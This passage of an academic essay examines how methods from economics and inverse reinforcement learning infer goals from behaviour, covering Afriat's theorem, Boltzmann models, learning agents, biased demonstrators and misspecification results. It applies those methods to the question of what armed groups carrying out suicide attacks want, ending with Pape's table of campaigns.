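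Charity is much less useful for choosing between the explanations that scholars of terrorism defend. Most of us can understand wanting a foreign army to leave or wanting comrades, and we might also have drawn too strong a lesson from the retreats that encouraged bin Laden, so charity permits all three explanations. Lewis wrote about a single person, not armed groups, so applying his principles to groups is an interpretation.

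The more serious objection is that the Rationalization Principle settles part of the dispute in advance. An observer who looks only for beliefs and desires that make each attack a good choice will never conclude that the attackers planned badly, so an observer who then reports that they are rational is only repeating the assumption. Lewis required only an approximate fit and allowed that for some human beings no set of beliefs and desires fits. But he did not say how bad the fit must be before we conclude that nothing fits, and we would need to know that to test Elster's suspicion that some attackers have no stable motives.

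Charitable interpretation also depends on the interpreter. Someone who cannot imagine dying for a cause will look for despair or deception behind a suicide attack, while someone who shares the cause will see the attacker as a soldier. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, W. V. O. Quine argued for, and Davidson took up, the thesis of indeterminacy, which is that no single assignment of meanings and beliefs is uniquely correct.

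Some researchers hope to replace our opinions about rationality with a scientific standard. They treat apparent errors as sensible uses of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Choices under different constraints

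Economists have tried to assume less about what people want and to observe more of their choices. In the 1930s and 1940s, Paul Samuelson showed that, under the basic assumptions of consumer theory, what a person buys at some prices limits what they would buy at others. *Afriat's theorem*, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967, gives an exact test of whether any stable goal could explain a record of purchases.

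Suppose a woman buys only bread and fish, and always prefers more of either.

| Day | Price of a loaf | Price of a fish | What she buys | What she spends | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €1 | €2 | 1 loaf, 2 fish | €5 | €4 |
| Tuesday | €2 | €1 | 2 loaves, 1 fish | €5 | €4 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had a euro left over for more food, so if she was choosing what she liked best, she must prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and again had a euro left over, so by the same reasoning she must prefer Tuesday's. No stable utility function can rank each basket above the other.

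The theorem generalises this reasoning to any finite number of purchases. As Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out, some utility function explains the record if and only if we can give every purchase *k* a utility φₖ and a positive number λₖ, roughly the value of one more euro on that day, so that for every pair of purchases

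φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ × (cost of basket *s* at day *k*'s prices − cost of basket *k* at day *k*'s prices).

In other words, a basket she turned down can be better than the one she bought by at most the value to her of the extra money it would have cost. In the example, the inequalities require Tuesday's utility minus Monday's to be at most −λ for Monday, and Monday's minus Tuesday's to be at most −λ for Tuesday. Adding the two inequalities gives zero on the left and a negative number on the right, which is impossible. An equivalent test is to look for cycles, in which a chain of choices ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

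A failure shows that no single utility function produced all the purchases, but not why. The woman may have changed her mind overnight, added up the prices wrongly or done Tuesday's shopping for a neighbour.

Passing the test shows that her choices are consistent with some goal, but it may not show which options she prefers. Suppose she had bought two loaves and one fish on Monday, and one loaf and two fish on Tuesday. Each basket costs €4 on the day she buys it and would cost €5 on the other day, so she never turns down a basket she could have had for the same money. If an extra euro is worth 1 to her on both days, the difference in utility between the baskets can be anything from −1 to 1. She may prefer Monday's basket, prefer Tuesday's, or like both equally.

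More purchases would narrow the range of possible utility functions but would not reduce it to one. This is because, as Krishnamurthy points out, stretching a utility function without changing how it ranks the options does not change what anyone buys.

The test also depends on assuming that more is better. Without that assumption, a shopper who cared about nothing, like the organisation that wants nothing, would pass every time, since any basket would be as good as any other. Someone who is consistently mistaken can also pass. If the woman wrongly believes that fish cures arthritis, her purchases may look exactly like those of someone who enjoys fish.

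Krishnamurthy mainly applies the method to an enemy radar. A drone changes how it moves, which serves the same purpose as changing the prices, and the observer checks whether the radar responds as if it were maximising some utility. Krishnamurthy also asks how a radar could hide its utility by deliberately acting less intelligently than it could. An armed group that knows it is being watched has a similar incentive to hide its goals.

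Applying the test to armed groups would require records of what each group could have done with its money and members at different times, as well as what it did. Even with shoppers, researchers seldom see one person choose under many different budgets, which is why Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls Samuelson's idea "more a thought experiment than a practical proposal". The more practical method, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, combines single choices by many people and adds assumptions about how preferences vary among them. For armed groups, that would mean assuming we know how the goals of Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers are distributed before we compare their attacks.

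### Separating what people want from what they expect

Afriat's shopper knows what she is getting, but in most choices people do not know what their actions will lead to, so an observer has to infer their expectations as well as their preferences. Manski illustrates the problem with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder either accepts the offer or leaves both players with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people value fairness.

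Manski considers two kinds of proposer. The selfish kind cares only about their own payoff, while the fair kind cares about the product of the two payoffs. Each may have any of three expectations about how the responder will react. With $10 to share, they make these offers:

| Expected chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
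| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $5, slowly at first | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% for $0 to 100% for $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

A selfish proposer with the first expectation offers $2.50, because a 75 per cent chance of keeping $7.50 is worth more than a certain $5. With the third expectation, the same person offers half, because a lower offer would probably fail. Four of the six combinations of goal and expectation lead to an even split, so an observer cannot tell from an even split whether the proposer is fair.

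Asking proposers what they expect would help in the first and third cases, where the two kinds of proposer make different offers when they have the same expectations. It would not help in the second, where both kinds offer $5. To distinguish the two kinds in that case, we would have to change the game, for example by making the responder accept every offer.

Wrong assumptions about beliefs can also make people seem indifferent to things they care about. Economists studying why young people go to college made different assumptions about how students predict their earnings. One assumed students expected the average income of earlier graduates in their field, while others assumed they correctly predicted their own earnings from their ability. Manski showed that if students ignore their ability when predicting their earnings, a researcher who assumes otherwise may conclude that they don't care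 about earnings at all. An analyst of terrorism could make a similar mistake by assuming that leaders know how rarely their attacks succeed, then concluding from their persistence that they don't care about success.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule, because ordinary people have to learn from limited evidence just as economists do, and economists often fail. If labour economists cannot agree on what a degree is worth, we should not assume that a teenager knows. The argument also applies to terrorism, since Pape and Abrahms disagree about whether it achieves political goals, and we have little reason to assume that a commander in hiding knows whether it does.

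Manski's solution is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities, as economists have increasingly done in surveys since the early 1990s. This works best when respondents have no reason to lie. Lewis similarly wrote that we can normally read people's beliefs from what they are disposed to say, unless they have some special reason for deception or secrecy. Leaders of armed groups usually have such a reason, so asking them works less well.

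### Models of choices with later consequences

The problem becomes harder when an action also affects which choices are available later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and computer scientists use to recover a reward function from such decisions. Their models are nearly the same, but they usually explain inconsistent behaviour differently. In the standard economic model, people always choose what is best for them but look inconsistent because observers can't see all their reasons. Computer scientists usually attribute the inconsistency to randomness in how the agent chooses. Both explanations can lead to the Boltzmann-rational formula, so choices alone do not distinguish a person with hidden reasons from one who chooses partly at random.

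An observer of such choices has to infer the rewards, the demonstrator's beliefs about what each action leads to, and the *discount factor*, which measures how much the future counts. Behaviour is not enough to determine all of these. With two situations and two actions, the policy consists of only two probabilities, one for each situation, but the observer has to infer nine numbers from it, four for the rewards, four for the beliefs and one for the discount factor.

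Suppose an invented group attacks 73 per cent of the time and otherwise waits. The Boltzmann formula turns these odds into a difference in value of about 1 in favour of attacking. This value includes whatever the group gets from the attack itself and whatever it expects to gain later. If each attack raises the chance of a withdrawal by 10 percentage points, the group may enjoy attacking by 1 and not care about the withdrawal. Or it may get nothing from attacking and value the withdrawal at 10. (For simplicity, the example ignores discounting and treats each choice separately.)

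Now suppose that an attack instead raises the chance of a withdrawal by 30 percentage points. The group that enjoys attacking will still attack 73 per cent of the time, while the group that wants the withdrawal will attack about 95 per cent of the time. If attacks stop affecting the chance of a withdrawal, the second group's rate will fall to 50 per cent. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine its rewards up to a constant. An observer who knows how the agent plans can therefore learn a lot about its goals from changes in its circumstances.

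The agent also has to know that circumstances have changed. If the group that wants a withdrawal does not notice that its attacks have stopped working, it will go on attacking 73 per cent of the time, and an observer who assumes rational expectations will conclude that it enjoys attacking for its own sake.

Economists who have data from only one environment often choose an *anchor action* in each situation and assume that they know its reward. If they also know the agent's beliefs and discount factor, the number of unknown rewards matches the number of probabilities in the policy, and they can solve for the remaining rewards. But the goals they infer can depend on the reward they assumed for the anchor. An analyst who gives waiting a value of zero both during the occupation and after it has assumed that the group does not value the withdrawal itself. The analyst will then infer that the group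 attacks because it enjoys attacking, even if it detests the attacks and only wants the army gone.

A perfect fit does not show that the anchor was right. Rawat and Rust describe a trivial method that sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. For the invented group, the rewards are about −0.3 for attacking and −1.3 for waiting, and they reproduce the behaviour exactly. The method is close to the degenerate decomposition in which the demonstrator wants to do whatever it does, and its predictions can fail once the environment changes.

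One can also assume an agent's goal and infer its beliefs. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this for professional tennis players in a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust describe. They assumed that a server values winning a game at 1 and losing it at 0, added some restrictions on what servers might believe, and concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. Abrahms also took the goal as known in a 2006 study of terrorism. But the rules of tennis specify what counts as winning, while our only evidence of an armed group's goal is what it announces.

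Rawat and Rust think the methods are useful despite these difficulties. They cite two models that economists fitted to the control group in a field experiment and that correctly predicted how the treatment group would behave. Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent, but drivers generally want to arrive, and they quickly find out if they took a bad road. Some predictions are also the same under every reward function that fits the data, so for those predictions it does not matter which function is chosen. Rawat and Rust admit that the assumptions behind such models are hard to verify, and that researchers have done little work on whether poor choices come from irrational beliefs or an inability to optimise. Much of the argument about armed groups depends on this distinction between false beliefs and planning errors.

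### Looking inside the demonstrator

If a demonstrator's behaviour fits more than one goal, we might look at how it makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann try this with Alice, the poker player who may be calling to win either Bob's money or his love.

They write two short programs for her. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both programs make her call, but in the first she wants to win money and in the second she acts out of love for Bob. Anyone who could read the program would immediately see which motive she had.

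This works only if the names in the program are accurate. Both programs store their estimate under a name that suggests Alice's chance of winning, but they would behave the same if the name were "X". Suppose X in the second program is really *Bob's* chance of winning. The same instructions then make the program call when Bob will probably lose, so its goal is now the reverse, to win the money.

We could try to find out what X means by seeing what changes it. If X rises whenever Bob looks confident, it seems to measure Bob's chances. But Alice may believe that confident players are usually bluffing, in which case X could be a mistaken estimate of her own chances. We still have to decide whether she is right about Bob and wants money, or wrong about him and wants love, so examining her program leaves the same ambiguity between beliefs and goals as observing her behaviour.

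Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to symbol grounding, the problem of how a symbol inside a system comes to mean something outside it. If Alice is human, the symbols are her brain states, which nobody has labelled. In practice we would watch her on other occasions, for instance when she already knew Bob's cards, and we would probably interpret those states correctly. But they point out that we would be relying on a huge number of normative assumptions about people. Internal evidence can still rule out explanations that behaviour leaves open. For example, a program that never examines the cards is not estimating anything from them, whatever its variables mean.

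### Demonstrators who are still learning

The methods so far mostly assume that the demonstrator's way of choosing is fixed. But people learn, and their early choices may be poor guides to what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers. In the paper's model, the learner sees the reward from each action, while an observer sees only the actions and has to infer the reward function as the learner goes along.

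They first assume that the learner has *no regret* in the long run. This means that the total reward lost by not always taking the best action grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by assuming that whatever the learner did last is what the learner likes best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's. For example, if the learner loses 100 over 10,000 steps, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per step. When there are several situations, the observer copies the learner's last action in each of them, and the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

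The observer can achieve this guarantee by copying the learner, without understanding the learner's goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, in general, nobody can recover the full reward function from such a learner. For example, suppose someone has watched only thrillers from the start, although comedies were available too. Thrillers may be worth 1 to this person and comedies 0, or each may be worth 0.5. The person has no regret in either case and behaves identically. However many films the person watches, the observer's guess will be wrong by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases, measured as the distance between the guess and the true pair of values.

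A similar limit would apply to an armed group that settled on suicide attacks after trying other methods, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not discuss armed groups. At most, the group's choice would show that it knew of no method that served it better. The choice would not show whether the next best option was nearly as good or hopeless, which a government would need to know before deciding how much to offer in negotiations.

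Better results are possible if the learner is Boltzmann-rational and its estimates of the rewards gradually approach the truth. The observer counts how often the learner takes each action and uses the Boltzmann formula to estimate the rewards from those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the average error in the observer's estimates shrinks towards zero with high probability. The learner's mistakes are useful because how often it takes the second-best action shows how close that action is to the best. The learner must have tried every action at least once, and the guarantee is weak for actions that it rarely takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a similar guarantee holds for predicting the learner's whole pattern of choices.

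The result also requires the observer to know how strongly the learner's choices respond to value. If a learner picks one action three times as often as another, the formula gives a difference in value of 1.1 at one level of responsiveness and 0.55 at twice that level. If the learner systematically preferred worse options, the sign of the difference would be reversed. The model assumes that no learner does this, as does the principle of charity.

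It also assumes useful feedback. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' learner sees the reward after every action, but the leaders of an armed group may wait years for a withdrawal and never find out whether their attacks caused it. If their feedback were as good as the film viewer's, decades of fruitless attacks would be strong evidence that they wanted something other than a withdrawal, but with poor feedback they may not have learned that the attacks were fruitless. New members who did not live through the early failures may also have to learn the same lessons themselves.

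Recruitment, unlike learning, may change a person's goal as well as their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who acts one way in ordinary life and another way after being manipulated. We can say either that the person is rational throughout and their goal now includes whatever the manipulator wanted, or that their goal is unchanged and the manipulator has overridden their ability to pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an action an override if it puts people in situations where their behaviour causes high regret by their own goals. To apply this to a young man who volunteers for a suicide attack after months in a small cell, we have to decide which goals are his own. The regret is very high by the goals he had before he joined, but there may be none by the goals he professes now. A complete record of his behaviour before and after joining would fit either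 a changed goal or an override.

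## Experiments that recover goals from demonstrators with known errors

Nobody can check an inference about a suicide attacker's goal, because nobody knows what his true goal is. Researchers in value learning avoid this problem by simulating demonstrators whose goals they choose themselves. They write a reward function and a planner that makes a particular kind of error, let the resulting agent act in a small simulated world, and give an algorithm only the agent's actions. They can then compare the reward function the algorithm infers with the one they wrote.

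These experiments can show whether a method works when its assumptions about the demonstrator are true and how badly it goes wrong when they are false, but not whether the assumptions are true of people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated their demonstrators because real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and an experimenter cannot assign them just one. Asking people to state their reward functions doesn't help much, because the experimenter must then make an assumption about how accurately people report what they want.

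### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman studied demonstrators who hold false beliefs or change their minds over time. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. *Hyperbolic discounting* produces this reversal by dividing the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. A "naive" agent does not foresee its own change of mind, while a "sophisticated" agent does.

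In a simulated town, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café. The route passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she walks to the café the long way round.

The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness are, given the route. The result is that Alice either behaves very randomly or is naive and likes the café somewhat better than doughnuts. If she liked it less, she would not have set out for it, and if she liked it much more, she would have walked past the doughnut shop. Beth's detour is harder to interpret. If the algorithm allows for ignorance, she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

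In another test, the demonstrator went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the demonstrator preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as random. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split.

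People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. A group of 120 people who had seen the demonstrator go to the café twice, and knew that the demonstrator was well informed, rated temptation as the best explanation. Groups that had not seen those visits more often suggested false beliefs or ordinary preferences.

Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard, which makes sense for simple everyday scenes. However, an algorithm may agree with human judges only because it shares their normative assumptions. The paper lists finding another standard as a priority.

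### How a systematic error becomes a preference

A Boltzmann-rational model can badly misread Alice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a meal at the café is worth 6 to her, a doughnut is worth 4, and *k* is 1. When she leaves home, the doughnut shop is 6 steps away and the café 8. The doughnut's discounted value is 4/7, or 0.57, and the café's is 6/9, or 0.67, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth the full 4, while the café is still two steps away and its discounted value is 6/3, or 2.

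If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula at that point, the difference of 2 means that she buys a doughnut on 88 per cent of evenings. An observer who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and does not discount the future will infer from the odds of 88 to 12 that a doughnut is worth 2 more to her than a meal at the café, when it is worth 2 less. Watching her for a year would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

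Choices made in advance would reveal the problem. If Alice had to order her dinner before leaving home and could not change the order, she would choose the café about 52 per cent of the time, but the observer's model predicts 12 per cent.

None of these experiments concerns armed groups, but analysts of such groups could make the same mistake. Suppose the leaders of a group value a negotiated withdrawal more than revenge, but give in to anger whenever the army kills one of their members. They will break one ceasefire after another, and an analyst who counts broken ceasefires will conclude that they prefer revenge. Commitments that the leaders make well in advance, especially ones that restrict what they can do later, would be better evidence of which they value more.

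### Learning the errors instead of assuming them

An observer who knew how Alice discounts the future could correct for it, but correcting for the wrong error can mislead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who blames short-term thinking instead may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

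Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network to represent it. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Six of the demonstrators were an optimal agent, a naive discounter, a sophisticated discounter, a short-sighted agent, and two agents that were over- and underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these.

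Shah and colleagues tried two main methods. One trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The other used no known rewards. It first trained the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations. To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

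| How the algorithm treated the planner | Share of possible reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Correct predictions of the optimal demonstrator's actions in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed it was Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
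| Learned it together with the rewards, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem in practice. When nothing pushed the planner towards rationality, the algorithm predicted the demonstrator's actions better than any other method but recovered almost nothing of the goal. An analyst could likewise forecast a group's attacks well while understanding almost nothing of its aims.

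Both learning methods beat the fixed assumptions on average, but not in every case. Assuming optimality often worked well for demonstrators without noise, since they usually ended up at the best square anyway. For the demonstrator whose only fault was noise, it earned just 8.5 per cent of the possible reward. The neural network also planned less well than an exact planning model. When the demonstrator was optimal, the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent for the exact model.

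Shah and colleagues had to assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, though they admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. They also had to assume either that some of the demonstrator's goals are known or that it is close to optimal. To use the method that relies on known goals on an armed group, we would need records of the group pursuing something we are sure it wanted, such as money, and we would have to believe that it plans its political campaigns in the same way.

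### Errors that reveal more than good choices

Chan and colleagues found that some mistakes make a demonstrator's goals easier to infer, provided the observer knows what the mistakes are.

In one of their simulations, a driver was joining a lane with two other cars in it. The driver had one of four possible reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed and other things. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars under all four, so watching the manoeuvre removed less than 1 per cent of the observer's uncertainty about which was the true one. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged. Watching this worse driver removed about half of the uncertainty.

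They found the same effect in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and 64 possible reward functions. They tested eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. After 30 observed steps, every kind except a distorted sensitivity to gains and losses had at least one degree that revealed more about the rewards than perfect rationality did. This comparison favors irrationality because it uses the most informative degree of each error, and many other degrees made inference worse.

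Behaviour reveals a goal only if a different goal would have led to different behaviour. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which one is better, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational chooser makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger, so the frequency of their mistakes also reveals its size. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases the rational policy reveals nothing about which of many reward functions is the true one, while the Boltzmann policy identifies it completely.

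All this depends on the observer having a roughly correct model of the demonstrator's errors. When an algorithm treated demonstrators with other biases as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the kind of error, but not its exact degree, was often enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption. By the same reasoning, an armed group that plans only a few weeks ahead might reveal its aims more clearly than a patient one, but only to an analyst who knew roughly how far ahead it planned.

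### How far a slightly wrong model can mislead

No model of human planning will ever be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model of the demonstrator, there is a demonstrator whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as you like, but whose goal the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a demonstrator who is unusually drawn to exactly the recorded actions. Because those actions occupy a tiny part of the range, this attraction hardly changes the demonstrator's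 overall behaviour, but it severely distorts what the observer infers. Hong and colleagues reasonably think such a demonstrator is unlikely to exist.

For the encouraging result, Hong and colleagues assume that the probability of an action responds smoothly to the rewards, in a technical sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/*c* times the average mismatch between the true and assumed policies, where *c* measures how strongly the assumption holds. So a more accurate model of the demonstrator lowers this limit on the error. But they also found a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

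The guarantee gives specific bounds for particular biases. If the observer is wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor, the mismatch between the policies is at most proportional to that error. But the multiplier grows quickly for patient demonstrators, and is a hundred times larger when the true and assumed discount factors are both close to 0.99 than when they are close to 0.9.

Hong and colleagues then tested their theory on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then shifted the observer's model of the players step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As they did so, the observer's estimate of the goal steadily improved.

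A game avoids the problem that Chan and colleagues described, because its rules set the players' goal. But the observer was already given that the players wanted to land on the pad, and had to infer only one number, the pad's position. The equivalent for an armed group would be to assume that it wants an army to leave a territory, and to infer only which territory.

### Which errors are harmless

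Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for guarantees that hold whatever the demonstrator wants. They asked whether the inferred reward function would have the same best policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it would rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their answers for an observer who uses the Boltzmann model and makes one error.

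| What the observer gets wrong | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly choices respond to value | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most frequent | Yes | Not always |
| How much the demonstrator values the future | Not always | Not always |
| What the demonstrator's actions lead to | Not always | Not always |

Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a demonstrator who chooses them 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann model correctly identifies the best option but puts the other two in the wrong order. In Alice's case, the model gets even the best option wrong because she chooses the doughnut most often. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who instead assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no margin for error at all.

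Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that an almost correct discount factor can still lead to a goal that is far from correct, contrary to what they had expected. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for two that rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the mistake about the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be 0.5 or more away from the true one, which means the two have little to do with each other. The same holds for mistakes about what actions lead to.

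This happens because the hidden bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged cancel out only at the right discount factor. An observer who believes the discount factor is 0.98 treats reward functions that differ only by such bonuses as equivalent, and may settle on any of them. If the true factor is 0.99, a bonus of 1,000 leaves a spurious reward of 10 each time the demonstrator enters the situation that carries it, which would outweigh real rewards of 1 or less.

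Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a nearly correct goal from a nearly correct policy. A demonstrator who very slightly prefers one of two options and a demonstrator who very slightly prefers the other both choose nearly at random, so they behave almost identically despite having opposite goals. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' squared distance because it would count those two goals as almost the same.

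These results conflict less than they appear to, because Hong and colleagues studied average errors with very few unknowns, while Skalse and Abate allowed every possible reward function and looked for the worst case. A sensible algorithm would probably avoid bonuses of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions may remove the worst cases, but whoever sets the limits must be sure they don't exclude the true goal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a synthesis of their work, Skalse and Abate argue that a completely accurate model will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

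Although neither pair of results is about terrorism, they suggest that misjudging how erratic a group's leaders are may do little harm, as long as the leaders usually choose what is best for them. Misjudging how patient they are, or what they believe their attacks achieve, is a greater concern because it can change the inferred goal entirely.

### Changing goals and imperfect demonstrators

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, relax the older assumption that the demonstrator's goal stays fixed. This makes the problem much more ambiguous, because a different reward function could apply at every step, so they look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record for as long as one reward function can explain the behaviour. When none can, it marks a change of goal and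 starts again from there. They prove that this always finds the smallest possible number of changes.

Such a method could in principle indicate when an armed group gave up one aim for another. But it assumes that the demonstrator always chooses by the same rule, one closely related to the Boltzmann formula. If a group kept its goal but acquired a new belief about what attacks achieve, the method could wrongly indicate a change of goal.

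The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires someone to declare an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret. It does not require any demonstrator to behave optimally, or a formula for how mistakes arise. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which each demonstrator stays within its limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

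The limit on regret affects which goals remain possible for the invented organisation that attacks when negotiation would work better. Its regret is 0.3 if it wants withdrawal and 0 if it wants comradeship or continued occupation, so a limit of 0.1 excludes withdrawal and a limit of 0.3 keeps all three goals. Both limits exclude the organisation that hates everything it does, which has a regret of 1, but keep the one that wants nothing, which has a regret of 0 because no action is worse than another for an agent without a goal.

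Kim and colleagues recognise this last problem. From the remaining reward functions, they choose the one that gives the demonstrators the greatest advantage over a policy known to be poor. They also fix the scale by making the rewards add up to 1, because otherwise one could bring any goal within the limit by shrinking its rewards.

The feasible-set method's main strength is that it can combine demonstrators who are all bad in different ways. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that carried the traveller to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured the regret of the truly best route under the inferred rewards, where 0 is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the method's score improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while the score of a standard method closely related to Boltzmann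 inference improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

The standard method failed because it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and nearly all of them ignored any given portal. It treated a common error as a preference, as the observer did with Alice. Kim and colleagues found a similar difference with a small language model that learned from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The feasible-set method rated a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, while the standard method did so only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

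Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right set of goals even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstrators must together rule out every seriously wrong reward function, and the declared limits must be true and fairly tight. The demonstrators must also share the same goal, so pooling the campaigns of several armed groups would assume much of what Pape set out to show.

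If nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. A programmer who can recognise good performance can do this, but an analyst of terrorism has no known goal to check the results against. The analyst would have to assume in advance how much a group loses through its own choices. Abrahms in effect assumed a large loss in his 2006 argument and almost none in his 2008 one.

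## Records of suicide attacks

Terrorism researchers have to work mainly from news reports, whereas researchers who simulate demonstrators can generate as many actions as they like and know the goal behind each one. For the 2003 study, Pape searched an online database of the world's news media for every suicide attack between 1980 and 2001, excluding those authorised by a state, and found 188. Not counting the attackers or the victims of 11 September, these attacks killed an average of 13 people each, compared with less than one for terrorist incidents in general.

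Pape concluded from the list that the organisations want to end occupations by democracies, and that occupying more countries may well lead to more attacks. Critics have mostly attacked the second conclusion, which is about risk, but the first, which is about goals, has a separate problem.

### Sixteen campaigns

Pape groups the attacks into campaigns. A campaign is a cluster of attacks against related targets, carried out by one organisation or several working together and publicly justified by a specific political goal. Only nine attacks were isolated. The rest belonged to 16 campaigns, which arose from seven disputes.

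| Dispute | Attackers | Campaigns | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | Tamil Tigers | 3 | 74 |
| West Bank and Gaza | Hamas and others | 5 | 55 |
| Lebanon | Hezbollah | 3 | 28 |
| Kurdish areas of Turkey | Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) | 2 | 9 |
| Saudi Peninsula | Al Qaeda | 1 | 5 |
| Chechnya | Chechen rebels | 1 | 4 |
| Kashmir | Kashmiri rebels | 1 | 3 |

(Pape puts the number of attacks in campaigns at 179, but the entries for the individual campaigns add up to 178.)

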